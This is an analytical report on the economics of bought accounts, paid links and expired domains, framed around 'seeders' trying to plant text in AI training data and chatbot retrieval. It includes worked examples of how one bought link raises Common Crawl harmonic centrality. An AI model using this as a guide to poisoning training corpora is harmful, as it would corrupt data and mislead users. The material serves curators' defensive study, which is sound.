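The audience explains more of the price. In the first version of their study, Cuevas and colleagues reported that the average channel for sale had 105,751 subscribers, or about $51 per thousand at a price of $5,400. They cite earlier research that found artificial subscribers priced at $16.52 per thousand, so sellers appear to charge extra for real people. Buyers may also be paying for income. In the marketplace study, 164 listings reported monthly earnings, with a median of $136, and a buyer might pay for that income without caring whether anyone trusts the account.

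Using $157 as the cost of an aged account would therefore overstate what many seeders have to spend, because that figure mixes plain accounts with small media businesses. A seeder who needs only an old login doesn't have to pay for an audience, and according to the independent evidence, which is dated, age alone adds a few cents to the price.

### What buyers do with YouTube channels

YouTube gives each channel an identifier that stays the same even if the owner replaces the name, description and every video. Cuevas and colleagues used it to follow the 4,641 channels from late October 2024 to the end of March 2025, checking each about every three days. They called a channel repurposed if its new name had no visible connection with the old one and its description did not refer to its past. They used a language model to apply this definition and checked a tenth of the channels themselves.

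The study found that 1,024 channels, reported as 23%, were repurposed in those five months. Together they had more than 193 million subscribers. Half of the channels that changed their handle, the unique name in the web address, did so within 28.5 days of going on sale. This only roughly indicates how quickly channels sell, since an owner could also give up on selling and start again under a new name.

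Afterwards, 545 of the repurposed channels (53%) carried what the study calls policy-sensitive content, on subjects that YouTube's rules regulate because people often abuse them. Ideological content, which includes politics, news, health and religion, appeared on 374 channels, and financial content such as gambling and cryptocurrency appeared on 286. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers switched from entertaining facts to political news, with no trace of its former identity.

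These figures describe the topics the channels discussed, and many of the channels may have discussed them honestly. The researchers worked from titles and descriptions and did not check whether any claim was true. Their first version used a narrower category, "potentially problematic" content, and found it on 37% of the channels. Other channels changed innocently, such as a sports page that became a musician's.

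In the 12 weeks after changing identity, repurposed channels gained subscribers on average, and grew faster than channels from the same marketplace that had kept their identity. New arrivals may hide some departures, and a new owner who posts often would attract people anyway. Still, the result suggests that most existing subscribers stayed because they either didn't notice the change or didn't mind it, so the channels kept some of their earlier trust, as expired domains do. The practice extends beyond accounts openly for sale. In a sample of 1.4 million channels, about 0.25% changed identity in roughly three months.

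### Why older accounts last longer, and when they don't

Age added little to an account's price, but Thomas and colleagues explain why "pre-aged" was still a selling point. Twitter's automatic checks disabled new accounts on weak early signs of misbehaviour, but required much stronger signs before disabling older ones, to avoid shutting out genuine users. An older account could therefore do more before Twitter acted.

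A buyer can still lose an account's age, followers and posting record all at once, because all five platforms in the marketplace study prohibit these sales and can ban the account. After the 2013 study, Twitter disabled 95% of the millions of accounts that the researchers had traced to the 27 sellers. When the researchers bought more accounts right afterwards, 90% were already suspended on arrival. For a time, buyers paid roughly the usual price for accounts that mostly didn't work.

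The risk that an account will disappear depends heavily on the platform. Of the 11,457 advertised accounts that Beluri and colleagues could check, 19.7% had gone. The rate was 48% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram, but only 5% on YouTube. These figures are an upper limit on bans, since some owners will have deleted or renamed their accounts. Cuevas and colleagues estimated that about 85% of advertised YouTube channels survived for 200 days, and repurposed channels did no worse than the rest. A buyer who loses half of their accounts before using them has paid twice the purchase price for each usable one.

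Sellers may also resell accounts they have already sold. In the 2013 study, somebody logged in to 10% of the accounts after the researchers had bought them, and sellers passed 6% on to other customers, typically within five days. One seller tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times. The researchers had deliberately left the passwords unchanged, so a buyer who changed them would lose fewer accounts.

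### Reddit and forum accounts

The marketplace studies leave out Reddit, which matters more to a seeder than Instagram because it consists largely of written discussion. Reddit gives each user a score called karma, which rises when other users upvote their posts and comments. DarkOwl reports high demand for Reddit accounts, with prices that seem to depend on karma. *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024*, a survey by another security company, DomainTools, lists websites that advertise aged Reddit accounts. No independent study seems to have checked the many prices that sellers publish.

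The effort needed to build such an account is easier to judge. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes an experiment that needed five Reddit accounts credible enough to join discussions. The accounts had to meet minimum ages, and the researchers also wanted them to have some karma. They earned about 100 karma points per account in a few weeks by posting regularly in video game communities.

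A modest Reddit account takes a few weeks of waiting and some casual posting to build. These are its dues, in Friedman and Resnick's terms, and they limit what a buyer should pay for one. An account for communities with higher thresholds would take longer to build, and a buyer in a hurry would pay more.

The clearest benefit of an old account is that it meets minimum-age requirements. Reddit's volunteer moderators may also be more lenient with established users, but nobody seems to have measured this. Readers may trust an account with a long history too, though the history doesn't tell them much. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh examined 51,129 comments from six communities about knives. The accounts that mentioned brands most were 4.5 years old, the same as a comparison group, so a reader could not have picked them out by age. The data do not show whether anyone paid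 these accounts, and they may simply belong to enthusiasts.

Reddit's checks depend mostly on behaviour. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects they are not. An old account that behaves normally may never face that test. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day and has reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. It is hard to know how many fake votes remain.

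A community can also make an account's age irrelevant by banning a topic for all accounts, old and new. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators of a large community about supplements and experimental drugs banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Companies that sell these products had been planting posts there for chatbots to pick up.

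### Whether an author's standing reaches the training text

The companies in Koebler's article want chatbots to find their posts when someone asks a question. A chatbot can find a post by searching Reddit as it answers, without having been trained on it. The companies' spending therefore shows that appearing in Reddit discussions has commercial value, but not that an old account gives a post more weight in training.

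If a curator keeps only the text of comments, the training data won't include the age of the accounts that posted them. Forums often show an account's age on a separate profile page, so a crawler that copies the discussion may not collect it. A comment's score is more likely to appear beside the text, but the extraction software may discard it along with the menus and buttons.

Data that comes directly from a platform could include more, such as each author's karma and joining date. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use content from Reddit's forums. If the data include those details, the companies could leave out comments by new or unpopular users. Curators have already used Reddit votes to choose which linked web pages to train on, but there seems to be no public evidence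 that OpenAI or Google filters comments by their authors' karma or account age.

Without such a filter, an account's age can help a seeder only until someone collects the text. Age can get a comment past a threshold and perhaps keep it online longer. If the platform later bans the account, the comment may disappear from the forum, but it remains in any copy a crawler has already made. So a seeder may need the account only until the next crawl, whereas a scammer who wants to keep an audience needs it to survive for months.

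## What paid links cost and what one bought link changes

A buyer can avoid the work of running a bought domain or account by paying an established website to link to them. Sellers offer two main products. A guest post is a new article, written by or for the buyer, that the site publishes with a link to the buyer's own site. A link insertion adds the link to an existing article. Marketers contrast both with earned coverage, in which journalists or site owners add a link because they think it will help their readers. Earned coverage still costs money, since somebody has to produce the material and persuade journalists to look at it. The money goes to the people who do this work, which marketers call digital PR, and not to the linking site.

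A casino mainly wants the link, so it may not care whether it buys a guest post or an insertion. The difference matters more to a seeder, because a guest post also puts the seeder's own text on an established site. Some seeders may only want to publish that text, with or without a link.

### Which links Google's rules forbid

Google treats paying for a link, or for a post that contains one, as link spam if the purpose is to raise search rankings. Payment in goods counts too, such as a product given in return for a review with a link. But Google allows sites to sell links as advertising if they mark them as "sponsored" or "nofollow" in the page's code. Readers don't see the mark, but search engines can use it to leave the link out of their rankings. Guest posts and insertions bought for ranking break the rules unless the site marks the links. Earned coverage needs no mark, because nobody paid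 the site.

Google is also wary of unpaid guest posts. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2020), John Mueller of Google said that sites should mark the links in these posts too, because the guest supplied them. Google's *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021) warns more narrowly of penalties for sites that publish or acquire links through "excessive" sponsored and guest posting without marking them.

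According to Google, if its systems catch a bought link, the buyer's site permanently loses any ranking benefit from that link. Many sellers evidently accept the risk, since BuzzStream's *Link Building Pricing and Costs* (2026) reports that few paid placements carry the "sponsored" mark.

A guest post can also rank in search results itself. Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site, so a weak article benefits from the good ones around it. A separate policy covers outside content that a site publishes mainly because of the site's existing standing with Google. Google may penalise such pages in results outside the European Economic Area, while inside it Google may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site.

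These rules apply only to Google's own results, including the AI answers in Search. Curators of training data don't have to follow them, and marking a link "sponsored" or "nofollow" may not affect a training crawl. Common Crawl includes all types of links in its map of the web, even links to images and fonts, and mentions no exception for marked ones, so a marked link probably counts as much there as an unmarked one.

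### What sellers charge

The largest recent set of prices comes from BuzzStream, which sells software for finding and contacting journalists and site owners. Its customers use the software to earn links, so BuzzStream benefits if bought links look like poor value. It took the prices for guest posts and insertions from a large link marketplace's database.

As of 20 October 2026, a guest post bought through a vendor cost $461 on average, and the lowest vendor price for the same site averaged $295, according to BuzzStream's *The Cost of Guest Posts, Based on 500k Sites* (2026), which bases these figures on 257,267 sites. BuzzStream calls the lower figure the "direct" price and the 56% gap a vendor markup, but it did not ask the sites what they charge. The gap is between typical and cheap vendors, so a buyer could avoid it by comparing offers. The sites themselves may charge less than $295.

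BuzzStream's *The Cost of Link Insertions, Based on ~420k Sites* (2026) found that link insertions cost $179 on average and were offered by 62,916 sites, or 14.9% of the database. The breakdown by Domain Rating covers the 41,783 of these sites with complete figures, and its average, weighted by number of sites, is also $179.

Prices rise with Domain Rating (DR), a score from 0 to 100 that the SEO company Ahrefs gives a site for its inbound links:

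| Domain Rating of the selling site | Guest post, "direct" | Guest post, via vendor | Link insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | $132 | $196 | $113 |
| 10–19 | $175 | $270 | $144 |
| 20–29 | $225 | $353 | $188 |
| 30–39 | $290 | $458 | $246 |
| 40–49 | $384 | $609 | $197 |
| 50–59 | $470 | $759 | $212 |
| 60–69 | $832 | $1,289 | $296 |
| 70–79 | $1,266 | $1,934 | $411 |
| 80 and above | $1,735 | $2,983 | $461 |

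A direct guest post costs 13 times as much in the top DR band as in the bottom one, while an insertion costs about four times as much. Insertion prices fall after DR 39 before rising again. They rise more consistently with a site's search traffic, from $137 for sites with up to 100 visits a month to $510 for those with more than 100,000.

These are all asking prices, and the average depends heavily on which sites the database lists. BuzzStream's *Guest Blogging* (2026) reports that the company's previous study, which covered about 26,000 sites, put the vendor average at $1,459. The new average is less than a third of that, although BuzzStream believes prices have gone up. The new database is about ten times as large and contains much weaker sites, with an average DR of 24 instead of 45.

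Earned coverage costs more per link. BuzzStream puts the cost at $1,250 to $1,500, based on campaigns that cost $5,000 to $10,000 and typically produce links from six or seven sites. Dividing the campaign costs by the number of sites gives a wider range, from about $710 to $1,670.

### How few of the sites are any good

Only 1.37% of the guest-post sites, or about 3,500, met BuzzStream's standard for high quality. A site needed a DR of at least 71 and at least 50,000 search visits a month, and those with a DR above 80 needed 100,000. Vendors charged an average of $3,130 for a post on a high-quality site and $6,018 for one in the top tier. Nearly 40% of the sites had no search traffic.

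BuzzStream classed 96.2% of the sites as low quality, but that category includes every site that didn't fit the other three. By that definition, a site with a DR of 65 and 80,000 monthly visits would count as low quality, because the middle tier stops below 50,000 visits. The quality bar also requires visitors, which a buyer who cares only about a site's position in the link graph doesn't need. Just over 4% of the sites selling guest posts, or about 10,000, had a DR above 70, which is a strong link score. That is roughly three times as many as met the full bar.

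News sites were the largest category, with 39,399 on offer, but only 4.2% of those with complete figures met the standard. Many seem to be news sites in name only. One uses the name BuzzStream but has no connection with the company. Gambling sites looked cheap at $238 a post because about 70% of them had no search traffic. The 108 better ones averaged $1,109 a post.

Established sites rarely sell insertions. BuzzStream found 143 sellers that met its standards, and the only .gov site in its database belonged to a Nigerian high court. The market therefore largely lacks the councils, hospitals and universities whose links made lapsed charity domains attractive to casinos. A buyer who wants their links may find it easier to buy a domain that already has them.

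### Why a buyer might pay thousands

For an ordinary business, a link is worth the search traffic it brings. BuzzStream estimates this by dividing the monthly value of a website's search traffic by the number of sites that link to it, then multiplying by 24 months. NerdWallet, a personal finance website, has search traffic valued at $37.4 million a month and 98,400 linking sites, which works out to about $380 a month per linking site, or $9,120 over two years. The same calculation gives $912 for Ahrefs.

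The method attributes all of a site's search traffic to links and values every link equally, so it probably overstates what one more link would earn. Still, it helps explain why financial companies can pay prices that would make no sense for a hobby site. A seeder who wants a link from the same publication has to compete with those companies, even if the seeder has no use for search traffic.

### What practitioners believe

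*The State of Link Building* (Tatarek, Lebedeva and Karpenkova, 2025) reports a survey of 518 SEO practitioners by Editorial.Link, which sells link building. The company contacted more than half of them individually on LinkedIn and found others through advertisements and email, so they don't represent the whole profession. Their answers are evidence only of what people who buy links believe.

Almost all of them (91.9%) thought their competitors bought links, and 56% doubted that Google was good at identifying and discounting paid links. On average, they considered $508.95 an acceptable price for one high-quality link. That is close to BuzzStream's vendor average for all guest posts, but about a sixth of its price for high-quality ones. Either the practitioners have a lower standard of quality or they expect to pay less than sellers ask.

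Nearly three quarters (73.2%) believed that links affect a site's chance of appearing in AI search results. Tatarek and colleagues' explanation is that Google's AI answers and ChatGPT draw on pages that rank well in ordinary search. As with the planted Reddit posts, this concerns what a chatbot looks up, not what it learns in training.

### What Domain Rating measures

Sellers often use Domain Rating to justify their prices. *Domain Rating* (Soulo, 2022) explains how Ahrefs calculates it. Each site that links to another passes on a share of its own rating, which is roughly that rating divided by the number of sites it links to. The calculation ignores "nofollow" links, additional links from the same site, and site age and traffic. The scale is logarithmic, so moving from 70 to 71 is much harder than moving from 20 to 21. A site's rating can also fall when the site has lost no links, because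 other sites have gained some.

A link's price reflects the seller's rating, but the buyer may receive very little of that rating. Soulo describes a site owner who got a link from TechCrunch, a technology news site with a DR of 93, and saw no change in their own rating. TechCrunch linked to about 100,000 other sites, so each one received a tiny share. A high DR can also be misleading, since large numbers of poor links can raise it. Soulo says some people inflated ratings this way for profit, and that Ahrefs has since blocked many of their methods.

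Google does not use these ratings. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) says that "reputation" or "authority" scores from outside services don't correspond to any of its own signals. In newer guidance, Google adds that outside tools have no access to its ranking data. Soulo reports that DR correlates strongly with search traffic. This can be true even though Google doesn't use DR, because sites that many others link to often do well in search for several reasons. But a seller who raises a site's DR with worthless links can charge more without the site doing any better on Google.

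Ahrefs uses DR to help decide how many pages of a site its crawler fetches. Common Crawl uses PageRank and harmonic centrality for a similar purpose, and a bought link affects those two scores very differently.

### One bought link

Suppose ten sites link directly to a hub, another 100 are two links away from it, and no other site can reach it. Harmonic centrality adds up one over each distance, so the hub scores 10 + 100 × ½ = 60. A newly registered site that nobody links to scores zero. Its owner then buys one link from the hub. Every site that could reach the hub can now reach the new site in one more step, so its score becomes:

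$$H = 1 + 10 \times \frac{1}{2} + 100 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 39.3$$

The 1 is for the hub itself. One bought link gives the new site about two thirds of the hub's score without lowering the hub's own score.

PageRank, by contrast, splits the hub's score among its links. If the hub's PageRank is 100 units, the amount that the new link passes on depends on how many links the hub has:

| Sites the hub links to, including the buyer | PageRank passed to the buyer | Buyer's harmonic centrality |
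|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 39.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 39.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.00085 | 39.3 |

Under PageRank, each new sale leaves less for the seller's earlier customers, while under harmonic centrality every customer still gets the full 39.3.

### Why a second link adds less

Suppose the buyer then pays for a link from a second hub, with the same ten sites linking to it and the same 100 sites behind them. Those 110 sites could already reach the buyer in just as few steps through the first hub, so the purchase adds only 1 point, for the second hub itself, and brings the total to 40.3. Another link from the first hub would add nothing, because Common Crawl's domain-level map records only whether one domain links to another.

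A second link helps more if it shortens many routes or opens new ones. If the second hub had 110 entirely different sites behind it, its link would add another 39.3. Under PageRank, by contrast, a link from a second hub with the same score and the same number of links as the first adds as much as the first link did, whichever sites are behind it.

Harmonic centrality also falls slowly with distance. Suppose the new site's only inbound link comes from an ordinary site whose only inbound link comes from the hub. The new site's score is then 1 + ½ + 10 × ⅓ + 100 × ¼, or about 29.8, three quarters of what a link from the hub itself would give. Sellers' prices fall much more steeply from the highest-rated sites to the lowest. A curator therefore can't infer from a site's high harmonic centrality that it has an expensive link, or that any important site chose to endorse it.

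### Why a score of 39.3 is not a rank

The real web is much larger than this example. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) describes a map of 118 million domains and 2.8 billion links between them. About 30 million of them, a quarter of all the domains, form a core in which a path of links leads from every domain to every other.

Any site with a link from this core receives a contribution to its score from all 30 million domains. If each domain were three links away from the seller, together they would add 10 million to the seller's score. They would be four links away from the buyer and add 7.5 million to its score. But many other sites also have a link from the core, so many of them must have scores of the same order of magnitude. A site's rank depends on how its score compares with all of these, and where scores are close together, a small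 difference could move it past a great many others. The buyer's rank can't be calculated from this example. Common Crawl also uses HyperBall, which estimates distances instead of measuring each one exactly, so the error could hide the small gain from a second link.

The small example also makes link farms, which are groups of sites created to link to a customer, look more useful than they are. Forty new sites that nobody else links to would add 40 points, slightly more than the hub's link. On the real web they would still add only 40, while one link in the core would add millions. Link farms have been widespread. Common Crawl estimated that spam clusters made up possibly half or more of the hosts (full site names such as blog.example.com) in a 2017 map.

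Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate than PageRank for this reason, and *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) described rankings based on it as less influenced by spam. But while it resists links from large numbers of isolated sites, it doesn't resist one well-placed bought link. Burns notes that a single link from a site deep in the web's core could raise harmonic centrality more than dozens from isolated sites.

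Most of the gain comes from joining the core's network of links. An expired charity domain that still has a link from a council is probably already part of it, so its buyer would gain much less from a paid link than the owner of a new domain.

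## Google's 2024 policy on expired domain abuse

When someone buys a closed charity's domain, a council's old link to the charity helps the buyer in search results only if Google still counts the link. On 5 March 2024, Google announced a rule against what it calls expired domain abuse, in which buyers try to profit from such links while offering users little in return. Google may rank offending sites lower or omit them from its results.

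### What the rule prohibits

The definition that Google published has four parts, and a site breaks the rule only if all of them apply:

1. Someone bought an expired domain.
2. The buyer repurposed it.
3. The buyer's main aim was to manipulate search rankings.
4. The content on the site has little or no value to users.

Google does not define "expired". The word plainly covers a domain that a registry has deleted and someone has registered again. It presumably also covers a domain that a registrar auctions after the owner misses the renewal date, even though the registry never deletes it. It doesn't cover a domain that the owner sells before the registration expires, whatever the buyer does with it.

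Google's examples of repurposing all involve an obvious change of subject. The announcement describes a former medical site now hosting poor casino content. The full policy adds three more: affiliate content (which earns commissions on sales) on a government agency's old site, commercial medical products on a medical charity's old site, and casino content on a former elementary school's site. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, calls these examples extreme and points out that many buyers do something milder, such as publishing vaguely related articles or redirecting the domain to another site. A redirect hosts no content, so the definition doesn't clearly cover it. However, Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, including kinds its policies don't describe.

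The third part concerns the buyer's motive, which Google has to infer. Google says that nobody commits this abuse by accident, and that visitors are generally meant to find the domains only through a search engine. Its instructions to the quality raters who assess its search results instead refer to a domain repurposed "primarily to benefit the new website owner", according to Affiverse's *Google overhauls spam definitions in major search quality update* (2025). Nearly every commercial site is meant to benefit its owner, so under that wording, whether a site counts as abuse depends almost entirely on the value of its content.

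The value of the content also matters a great deal under the policy's own wording. Google allows an old domain name on a new, original site designed to serve people first. A dentist could buy a closed practice's domain only for its links, publish helpful advice there and stay within the rule.

Google's second reason for the rule is that repurposed domains can mislead users into thinking the new content belongs to the older site. It gave this reason in a companion post, which TheDomains' *Google adds Expired Domains Abuse to their report spam tools* (2024) quotes. But deception is not part of the definition, so a useful site that visitors mistake for its predecessor doesn't break this rule.

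### Two policies announced on the same day

Google announced two other policies alongside the one on expired domains. One covers scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. The other covers site reputation abuse, which means publishing outside content, such as some guest posts, on an established site to exploit that site's standing.

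| | Expired domain abuse | Scaled content abuse | Site reputation abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the spammer exploits | A previous owner's reputation | The number of pages | The current owner's reputation |
| Who controls the site | The buyer of the domain | Anyone | The established owner, who publishes an outsider's content |
| Number of pages needed | No minimum | Many | No minimum |
| Enforcement began | March 2024 | March 2024 | May 2024 |

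Without a separate rule on expired domains, Google's policies on site reputation abuse and scaled content abuse would miss some buyers. After the sale, the buyer's pages are the site's own content, so the site reputation policy doesn't cover them. If the buyer puts up a casino site with ten pages written by hand, the scaled content policy doesn't cover it either.

The policies can also overlap. A buyer who fills an old domain with thousands of machine-written articles probably commits both expired domain abuse and scaled content abuse. If the site then disappears from Google, outsiders usually can't tell which policy Google applied.

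Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that moving offending content to another established site may create the same problem there, but moving it to a new domain with no established reputation is "far less likely to be an issue". A publisher who instead moved it to an expired domain with a good reputation might break Google's rule on expired domains.

### What Google held before 2024

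About 25 years ago, Google's browser toolbar displayed PageRank scores, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Explains Expired Domains And Ranking Issues*. Buyers could choose an expired domain with a high score and point it at their own website to raise the website's ranking. Even names that nobody had ever registered could have PageRank, because people had linked to them through typing errors or used them as made-up examples in forums. The article's author, Roger Montti, writes that Google closed the loophole in the early 2000s by resetting the PageRank of such domains.

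Google later played down any remaining advantage. Search Engine Journal reported that John Mueller, who often answers website owners' questions for the company, said expired domains received no ranking bonus. In December 2022 he called repurposed domains "SEO-flotsam, index-cruft", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's John Mueller* (2022), and said search engines had plenty of practice in handling them. On another occasion before the policy, he said that no single sign shows that someone is abusing an expired domain, but Montti noted that Mueller did not say whether Google resets the old links.

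Google has a good reason not to reset a domain's reputation signals whenever the domain gets a new owner. Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, gave the example of TechCrunch, a technology news site that had passed through several corporate owners while remaining the same kind of site. His example appears in *Scammers snatch up expired domains vexing Google*, an article still available from BusinessGhana. Google therefore has to judge whether the site itself has changed, which is harder than noticing a new owner.

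Search Engine Journal's *An In-Depth Look At Google Spam Policies Updates And What Changed* (2024) argues that Google would not have introduced the policy if expired domains gave no advantage. That seems broadly right, although a company can also ban tactics that usually fail. The earlier denials and the new rule are compatible if Google's systems caught most repurposed domains but missed enough to keep the trade profitable.

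### How Google enforces the rule

Google's automated systems look for spam constantly. The company announces notable improvements to these systems as spam updates, and it released one with the new policies. Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reports that this update applied worldwide and Google expected it to take up to two weeks.

Google's staff can also review a site and impose a penalty, known as a manual action. The owner receives a notice through Search Console, Google's free service for website owners, and can ask for reconsideration after fixing the problem. Owners can't request reconsideration of an automated demotion. They have to change the site and wait for Google's systems to detect that it now complies, which can take many months.

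The public can report expired domain abuse through Google's spam reporting form. Google added the option at the end of May 2024, nearly three months after announcing the rule, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024).

These penalties hurt a business that depends on one domain much more than a spammer who owns hundreds. The spammer can abandon the penalised domain and buy another, losing little more than the price of the replacement and the work of setting it up. Google's rules on circumvention partly address this. If someone opens new sites to continue breaking the rules, Google may make them ineligible for features such as Discover, its personalised feed of articles, and may remove more of their pages from Search. To do this, Google first has to work out that the same person runs the sites.

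A buyer may also inherit an expired domain's bad reputation with Google, even when Google doesn't let a good reputation carry over. *Google Says Previous Spammy Domain History Can Be Problematic For A While* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Mueller's explanation that Google collects signals about a site over a long period, and that a domain's consistently bad past can affect a new site "for a period". He recommends checking old copies of the site in the Internet Archive before buying.

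### The rule in 2025 and 2026

Google has barely changed this rule. The definition and the three examples in the full policy were the same in April 2025 and November 2026 as in 2024. Over the same period, Google rewrote its site reputation policy. *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (Montti, 2026) dates that policy's exception for the European Economic Area to August 2026. The expired domain rule has no such exception.

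Google has also broadened its general definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI responses in Search. The rule on expired domains still mentions only rankings, but using an expired domain to influence AI responses would now count as spam under the general definition.

It is hard to tell how much Google's recent spam updates have done about expired domains. One ran from 26 August to 22 September 2025 (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025). Another took less than a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026), and a third took two days, according to its *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). The latest of these ran from 18 to 21 August 2026, according to Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026).

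Google called the March and June updates "normal". Search Engine Roundtable says they enforced some of the spam policies, but not those on paid links or site reputation. The updates may have targeted expired domain abuse, though Google did not single it out. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) presents four case studies. The problems it lists include machine-written text, scaled content and thin affiliate pages, but not expired domains. Four sites are too few to show what the August update did overall.

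### Dead publications under new owners

The Hairpin, a women's website with a devoted following, stopped publishing in 2018. Its domain expired in 2023, and Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian DJ who runs websites as a business, bought it and filled it with machine-written articles. He kept some of the original articles but replaced their authors' names with the names of men who had no online presence.

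The Hairpin fits all four parts of the definition, including motive, since Vujinović told Wired that he had bought the domain for its authority and reputation. In On the Media's *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, he says he looks for sites such as that of a closed restaurant with links from the BBC and Forbes. He says he buys between one and ten sites a day and owns more than 2,000. Kate Knibbs, the Wired journalist who interviewed him, confirmed that he owned at least a few dozen.

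TUAW, short for The Unofficial Apple Weblog, looks very similar to readers but fits the definition less well. AOL closed the blog in 2015. Yahoo sold the domain to Web Orange Limited in 2024, according to an Engadget report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Blog TUAW Returns as A.I. Slop*. The sale did not include the old articles. Christina Warren, who had left the blog 15 years earlier, found her name on more than 1,500 articles beside an AI-generated portrait. Boing Boing's *the unofficial apple weblog returns as plagiarized hyperslop* (2024) reports that the same happened to other former writers.

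Yahoo sold this domain, so it had not expired in the ordinary sense. If Google reads its definition literally, it would have to act under another policy, such as the one on scaled content. The new owner borrowed a reputation much as Vujinović did, but acquired the domain by different legal means.

The Ashland Daily Tidings raises a question about the second part, repurposing. The Oregon newspaper was founded in 1876 and closed in January 2023, and its domain then became inactive. A website under its name soon reappeared with eight supposed reporters. Haas (2024) found in *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism* that several were real journalists who didn't know their names were being used. One was Joe Minihane, a British writer who had visited Oregon once, on holiday. Many of the articles closely followed reports from other local newsrooms, with new headlines and altered wording.

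A local news site that still publishes local news has not obviously changed its purpose, even if it steals its articles. Those articles may also have some value to a reader who hasn't seen the originals. Google's policy on scraping fits this case better, because it covers sites that copy articles, change them slightly and republish them.

Google acted against the revived newspaper through its advertising business. After Haas contacted the company, it removed its adverts from particular pages, but the home page still carried them on 2 December 2024. The newspaper was still in business nine months after the new policy, but Haas does not report where it ranked in search, so it is unclear whether Google's search engine was sending it readers.

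### A fan and a new business

Suppose a fan buys the lapsed domain of a model railway site, restores the old guides with the author's permission and adds new ones. The fan would comply with Google's policy because the site continues its original purpose and offers something useful, even if the old links made it easier to find. Adverts or affiliate links would not change that, since Google allows both on useful pages.

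Some people buy a dead site's domain only to protect it. In Tedium (2024), a former employee of a publication called Link describes reading Warren's complaint about TUAW, then finding Link757.com unregistered and buying it. The writer encourages other former employees to do the same before spammers can. A new owner who leaves the domain unused doesn't borrow its reputation.

An unrelated but useful business is also exempt, but its site can still have trouble appearing in Google's search results. *Google Explains Expired Domains And Ranking Issues* describes a new company whose domain had belonged to a bankrupt firm of the same name. Google had indexed the new site and showed no errors, but the site didn't appear even in searches for the company's name. Mueller replied that a domain's old state sometimes takes a long time to wear off, particularly if the domain has been parked, and that the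 owner could do nothing within Google to speed this up. He suggested attracting visitors through LinkedIn, YouTube and similar sites in the meantime.

Mueller did not say that the company had broken any rule. Its experience suggests that Google's ordinary ranking systems can hold back honest buyers whom the spam policy exempts, and that an old domain may not always give its buyer a head start.

### Whether repurposed sites lost their rankings

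No independent study seems to have compared how repurposed domains ranked before and after March 2024. When Search Engine Roundtable asked what share of searches the first spam update affected, Google would not say. The remaining evidence comes from individual cases, the most prominent of which involve Vujinović's sites.

The Hairpin had disappeared from Google's results by the end of March 2024, within weeks of the Wired article. Google may have removed it under the new policy, but the publicity could also have prompted a review that other sites did not receive.

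Lambert (2024) reports in *AI Clickbait Kingpin Gets Punished by MediaVine and Google* that The Frisky, another former women's site that Vujinović bought, went from about 30,000 visitors a month to none. She attributes the fall to Google's action against machine-written text, which her employer, Originality.ai, sells software to detect. Knibbs had said before the new policy that the site was losing traffic. In March 2024, Google also changed several of its main ranking systems to show less unhelpful content. The fall is good evidence that an old reputation could not protect a site full of poor articles, but it doesn't show how much the rule on expired domains contributed.

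Outside measurement has also become harder. During the August 2025 spam update, Google removed a setting that tracking tools had used to collect more results per page. Search Engine Roundtable says the end of the update was then almost impossible to track.

A convincing test would put similar new content on expired domains and on fresh ones, and track both groups for months. According to Montti, Google can give new sites a temporary boost, and without the fresh domains for comparison, a researcher could mistake that boost for the effect of old links. If reused sites do rank highly "for a short time", as the SEO consultant claims, the boost could be the reason.

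### Fake stories in Google Discover

The best-documented failures since 2024 are in Discover, which recommends articles to people who haven't searched for anything. In autumn 2025, it showed false stories about pensions, driving licences and bus passes to large audiences in Britain. *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* (Waugh, 2025) reports an estimated 41 million views for one story about driving licences. The estimate comes from commercial tools that Malcolm Coles, the consultant who spotted the stories, describes as imperfect.

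Two weeks later, Waugh (2025), in *Google promises Discover 'fix' as more fake AI stories top rankings*, found more of them. A site named after a solar power project carried a false story about free television licences that was visible to 2.95 million people. Other sites had names suggesting a school and an events business. Coles thought the spammers were "probably" buying lapsed domains. Google said it was working on a fix for this type of spam.

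The names suggest that these sites used expired domains, but Waugh gives no registration histories for them. In October, Coles had complained about "brand new domains", which would have no earlier reputation to borrow. Search Engine Land's *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem* therefore presents the purchase of expired domains as a theory.

Evidence from France is stronger. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist who has catalogued more than 8,300 machine-written sites in French, told Waugh that most of the operators buy expired domains that Google News or Discover used to include. By 2025, more than 75 such sites had appeared in Discover in France, and 15 had reached its top 50 news sites. Several stayed there for months. Manach also describes operators who buy fake clicks to make stories look popular, so the old domain isn't the only reason for their success.

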